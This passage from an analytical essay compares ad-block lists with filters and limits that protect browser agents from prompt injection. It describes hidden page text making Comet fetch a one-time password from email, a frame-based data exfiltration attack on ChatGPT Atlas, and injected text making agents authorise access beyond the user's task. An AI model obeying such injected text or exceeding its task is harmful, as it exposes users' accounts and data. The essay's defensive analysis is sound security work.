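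The dispute then moved to copyright. Axel Springer argues that an ad blocker unlawfully alters the program code of its web pages. heise online's *Copyright* reports that two Hamburg courts rejected this argument, but the Federal Court of Justice sent the case back in July 2025. In Bundesgerichtshof's *I ZR 131/23* (2025), the court explained that judges may assume a work is protected and still find no infringement only if they have clearly identified the work and the features that earn it protection. A filter that deletes elements from a page for an agent might face the same claim. A filter that edits only the text copied to the model seems safer because it leaves the page's code alone.

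Both readings are partly true. eyeo charges to let ads through, but advertisers also have to change what they show. The deal is possible because the advertisers are identifiable companies with income to share, and because a less intrusive ad still gives them most of what they want.

Payment can also influence the filter. The Bundeskartellamt investigated eyeo's contract with Google and objected to clauses that limited eyeo's freedom to develop its products, expand and invest. It closed the case in January 2019 after the companies amended the contract. A filter for agents could have a similar problem within one company, since Google both sells ads and makes an agent that reads pages containing them.

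### Who could bargain over injected instructions

Websites that want to protect their content are the most promising to bargain with. Most of the hosts on which Khodayari and colleagues found injections carried instructions meant to protect content. A site might drop these instructions in return for a licence fee, or if it could rely on an access signal, a standard notice of what software may do with a page. The software that fetches the page could obey the signal, so the site would have no reason to write instructions for the language model.

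But a promise from one company doesn't bind the others. Suppose the developer of a shopping agent agrees to respect the signal, while an unknown scraper ignores it. The site still has a reason to keep its instruction to return random numbers, and the shopping agent will still encounter that instruction. Advertisers didn't have this problem with eyeo, because eyeo controlled both the blocker and the exemption.

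A shop could in principle pay an agent's developer to let through a message asking the agent to recommend its products, much as advertisers pay eyeo to let their ads through. This would be bad for users, because a person who sees an exempted ad can recognise and ignore it, but the user of an agent may see only a recommendation. Walls and colleagues' respondents objected most to ads that looked like content, and an agent's answer could hide the sponsor completely.

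Naming and penalising these companies seems more practical. A shop has a brand and wants customers, so it has something to lose if agents rank its products lower or tell users that it tried to manipulate them. But the penalty would have to depend on who wrote the instruction, because otherwise a shop's competitors would post comments containing such instructions to get it demoted.

EasyList's experience with self-promotion suggests that partial exemptions can be abused. According to eyeo, EasyList once allowed shops to advertise their own products on their own sites. Some retailers then sold those positions to other companies, including sellers of overpriced or irrelevant products, and EasyList's editors began blocking them. If a rule let a shop give agents helpful directions about its own site, the shop could likewise sell space in those directions to other companies. *Time* has already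 put a bank's sponsored copy in its pages for AI systems.

Exemptions also need protection against forgery. Acceptable Ads let companies that run parked domains (unused addresses filled with advertising) identify their sites with a cryptographic signature. This let Adblock Plus exempt at least 2.7 million domains without listing them. But the keys were only 512 bits long, and Walls and colleagues broke each one in about a week with eight desktop computers. A test site using a broken key then showed its ads to users with every blocking rule switched on. A longer key would prevent this attack, but the editors would still have to trust each key's holder with everything on its sites.

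Nobody can make such a deal with thieves. They hide their identities, no harmless version of the theft would satisfy them, and paying them would attract more thieves. Their anonymity also protects them from public shame. But payment companies can close the accounts thieves use, which sets thieves back more than blocking a phrase does.

### Who would pay for a shared list

Volunteers built EasyList because ads annoyed them. Injected instructions rarely annoy people in the same way, and fees like those that support eyeo would have to come from the attackers that a filter for agents is meant to stop. The work is therefore left to companies that have agents, browsers or security products to protect.

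Microsoft pays for SmartScreen, its service against phishing and malware, as part of its own products, so it doesn't need income from the sites it blocks. A developer could pay for a list of injected instructions in the same way, but getting competitors to share one would be harder.

Developers have some reasons to share the attacks they discover. Attackers copy wording and reuse payment accounts, so a discovery by one company could protect the users of another. Smaller developers see less traffic and would gain the most. But a report of a successful attack reveals a weakness in the product and may include a user's private text. A company that spends more on security can advertise a safer agent, and it loses part of that advantage by sharing its findings.

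In *AI Injection Attacks*, Lawrence says companies are racing to give agents more power because each fears losing the market to a less cautious competitor. He compares the race to the build-up of nuclear missiles during the Cold War. A company in this race may see work on a common list as a delay.

The responses to one security report suggest that cooperation would be uneven. Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to seven developers more than 60 days before publishing *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Brave, Google and Microsoft gave what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied when the paper appeared.

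Companies would probably find it easiest to share the addresses of scam sites and the accounts that receive the money. These reveal little about any model's weaknesses, contain no private messages and are harder for an attacker to replace than a sentence. Developers would be most reluctant to share the exact wording that fooled their own agent, though that wording may be the most useful addition to a phrase list.

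### What a miss costs

An advertisement that EasyList misses is only seen, but an injected instruction that a filter misses can do much more harm. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by Brave's security team in which a user asked Perplexity's Comet to summarise a page. Hidden text on the page made Comet fetch a one-time password from the user's email.

The same paper concludes that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking. Taken literally, that would rule out every filter, because none has a failure rate of zero. It is more useful to estimate how often a filter would fail and how much harm each failure could do.

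The two illustrations below do this for ordinary browsing and for attacks aimed at particular users. The rate of eight injected pages per million comes from Khodayari and colleagues' search of the public web, and the other rates are assumptions.

| | Illustration 1: ordinary pages | Illustration 2: targeted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pages or messages the agent reads | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Number with an injected instruction | 8 | 100 |
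| Share the filter misses | 5% | 10% |
| Instructions that reach the model | 0.4 | 10 |
| Share of those the model obeys | 1% | 5% |
| Expected hijacks | 0.004 | 0.5 |

In the first illustration, an agent that opens 100 pages a day with the filter would be hijacked about once in 6,800 years. A developer with ten million such users would see about four hijacks a day, instead of 80 without the filter. Most would do little harm, since the most common injections are requests for things like random numbers. If attempted data theft were as rare among the hijacks as among the instances Khodayari and colleagues found, the developer would see one attempt about every ten months. But their search started from known phrases, so it would have missed many scams disguised as part of a task.

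At rates this low, the filter's mistakes matter a good deal. It prevents 0.076 hijacks per million pages, so a classifier that wrongly withheld 1% of harmless pages would withhold about 130,000 of them for each hijack it prevented. Khodayari and colleagues' phrases matched only harmless text on about nine pages per million, so a phrase list that withheld those pages would withhold roughly 120 for each hijack prevented. For random pages, the cheap, simple phrase list looks like the better choice.

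In the second illustration, by contrast, one attempt in 200 succeeds even though the filter stops 90% of them. The attacker can also choose how many messages to send, and 10,000 would produce about 50 hijacks. If the attacker first revised the wording until the filter missed 90% of attempts, 100 messages would produce 4.5 hijacks instead of 0.5.

Averaging the two cases would be misleading. A developer who measured only ordinary browsing could report an extremely low hijacking rate while a few users with valuable accounts faced a serious risk.

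### The comparison with phishing

Phishing blocklists are a closer comparison for these costly cases than EasyList. A phishing site is a fake website that tricks people into giving up passwords or money, so a single miss can be expensive. The criminals expect to lose their sites and keep making new ones.

Delays that are acceptable for EasyList would make a phishing list nearly useless. Suppose a fake bank site operates for 24 hours. A list that took six hours to add it could cover at most 75% of the site's life, and one with EasyList's old eight-day delay would cover none.

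Phishing lists also have two advantages that a list of injections would lack. A phishing site is entirely hostile, so the list can block its address without removing anything the user wants, and any target who recognizes the scam can report it.

An agent's memory creates a further problem. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a phishing page that gives a false telephone number for a bank. The agent may recognise the page as fake but still save its contents. Weeks later the user asks for the bank's number, and the agent supplies the false one because it no longer knows where the number came from. A list that added the site on the second day would not remove the number from memory. A filter for injected instructions would have missed it because a telephone number isn't an instruction.

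### What a hijacked agent can reach

Browsers limit the damage a malicious page can do. Under the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, a page from one site cannot read or change a page from another, even when one is in a frame inside the other. If someone has a bank account open in one tab and a malicious site in the next, the malicious site cannot read the account page.

An agent can get around this policy by carrying information between the two sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They made test websites with frames from other sites, then checked what each agent could read and do.

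Four of the seven agents could read a frame from another site: ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. All four could also type into pages, so an attacker who got an instruction past the model's own defences could use the agent to copy information from one site to another.

The researchers completed the attack only on Atlas. The user asks for a summary of a page, and an instruction on the page tells the agent to include the frame's contents and put the summary into a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, using the frame to steal from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because many sites with private information block loading inside frames, but plenty of them contain advertising frames. A network rule that blocked the advertisement would prevent this version by keeping the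 frame off the page.

The other three agents declined to follow instructions on a page. The researchers used simple wording and didn't try to write a sophisticated injection, so these refusals don't show that the agents are safe. Claude for Chrome could do the most damage if an injection succeeded, because it can run its own code in any page. Claude for Chrome and Atlas could also read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

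Brave's Leo, Copilot in Edge and Firefox's AI Mode did not read frames. Firefox was the most restrictive, since its agent received a page's text only when the user pressed a button to summarise the page. These browsers were safer because their agents could do less. For example, none would fill in a text box.

### Limits that hold when the filter fails

Lawrence suggests limiting an agent's power by having a person approve each action, or by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's accounts or data. A hijacked agent could do little harm in a sandbox, but a sandboxed agent also couldn't run the sort of errands people want an agent for, such as booking a restaurant, ordering flowers and emailing a reminder to the user's wife.

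Approval has weaknesses too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often overlook warnings and become less careful when they are frequently asked for permission. The agent may also answer the request in the user's place. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that text injected into a page can make a browser agent authorise access not mentioned in the user's task. Requests for approval should therefore be rare and appear somewhere the agent cannot click.

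Other limits need no decision from the user at the time. Anthropic stops Claude for Chrome from opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks. A developer can also give the agent credentials that work only for the current task. *The Agent Clicks Approve* cites an experiment that submitted the same model action under broad credentials and under credentials limited to the task. The credentials determined whether the action went through.

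Roesner and Kohlbrenner also suggest that browsers track or limit what an agent carries from one site to another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes attacks that could test such a limit. In these attacks, a language model repeatedly rewrites the text injected into a page to make the agent move data between sites. Even a perfect limit would not stop an injection that stayed within one site, such as a message in a user's inbox telling the agent to forward other messages.

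Where money is at stake, a simple spending limit can matter more than a better filter. Unit 42 found one injection written to obtain $5,000. The table shows the expected loss per targeted attempt, assuming that a successful attack steals that amount and that the model still obeys 5% of the instructions it receives.

| Share of attempts the filter misses | No spending limit | $50 limit without approval |
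|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12.50 | $0.13 |
| 10% | $25 | $0.25 |
| 90% | $225 | $2.25 |

Halving the filter's misses halves the loss, while the limit cuts it by 99%. With the limit, a filter that misses 90% of attempts leaves a smaller loss than one that misses 5% does without the limit. The calculation assumes that the user refuses the larger request and that the agent can't make the payment repeatedly, so the limit should apply to a day's total spending.

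To protect data, the useful limit is on what the agent can read. A spending limit doesn't protect data, because a single stolen password can open a whole account. An agent that has to send one calendar reminder needs permission to send it, but not to search the inbox. If it can't search the inbox, an injected instruction can't make it fetch a one-time password from there.
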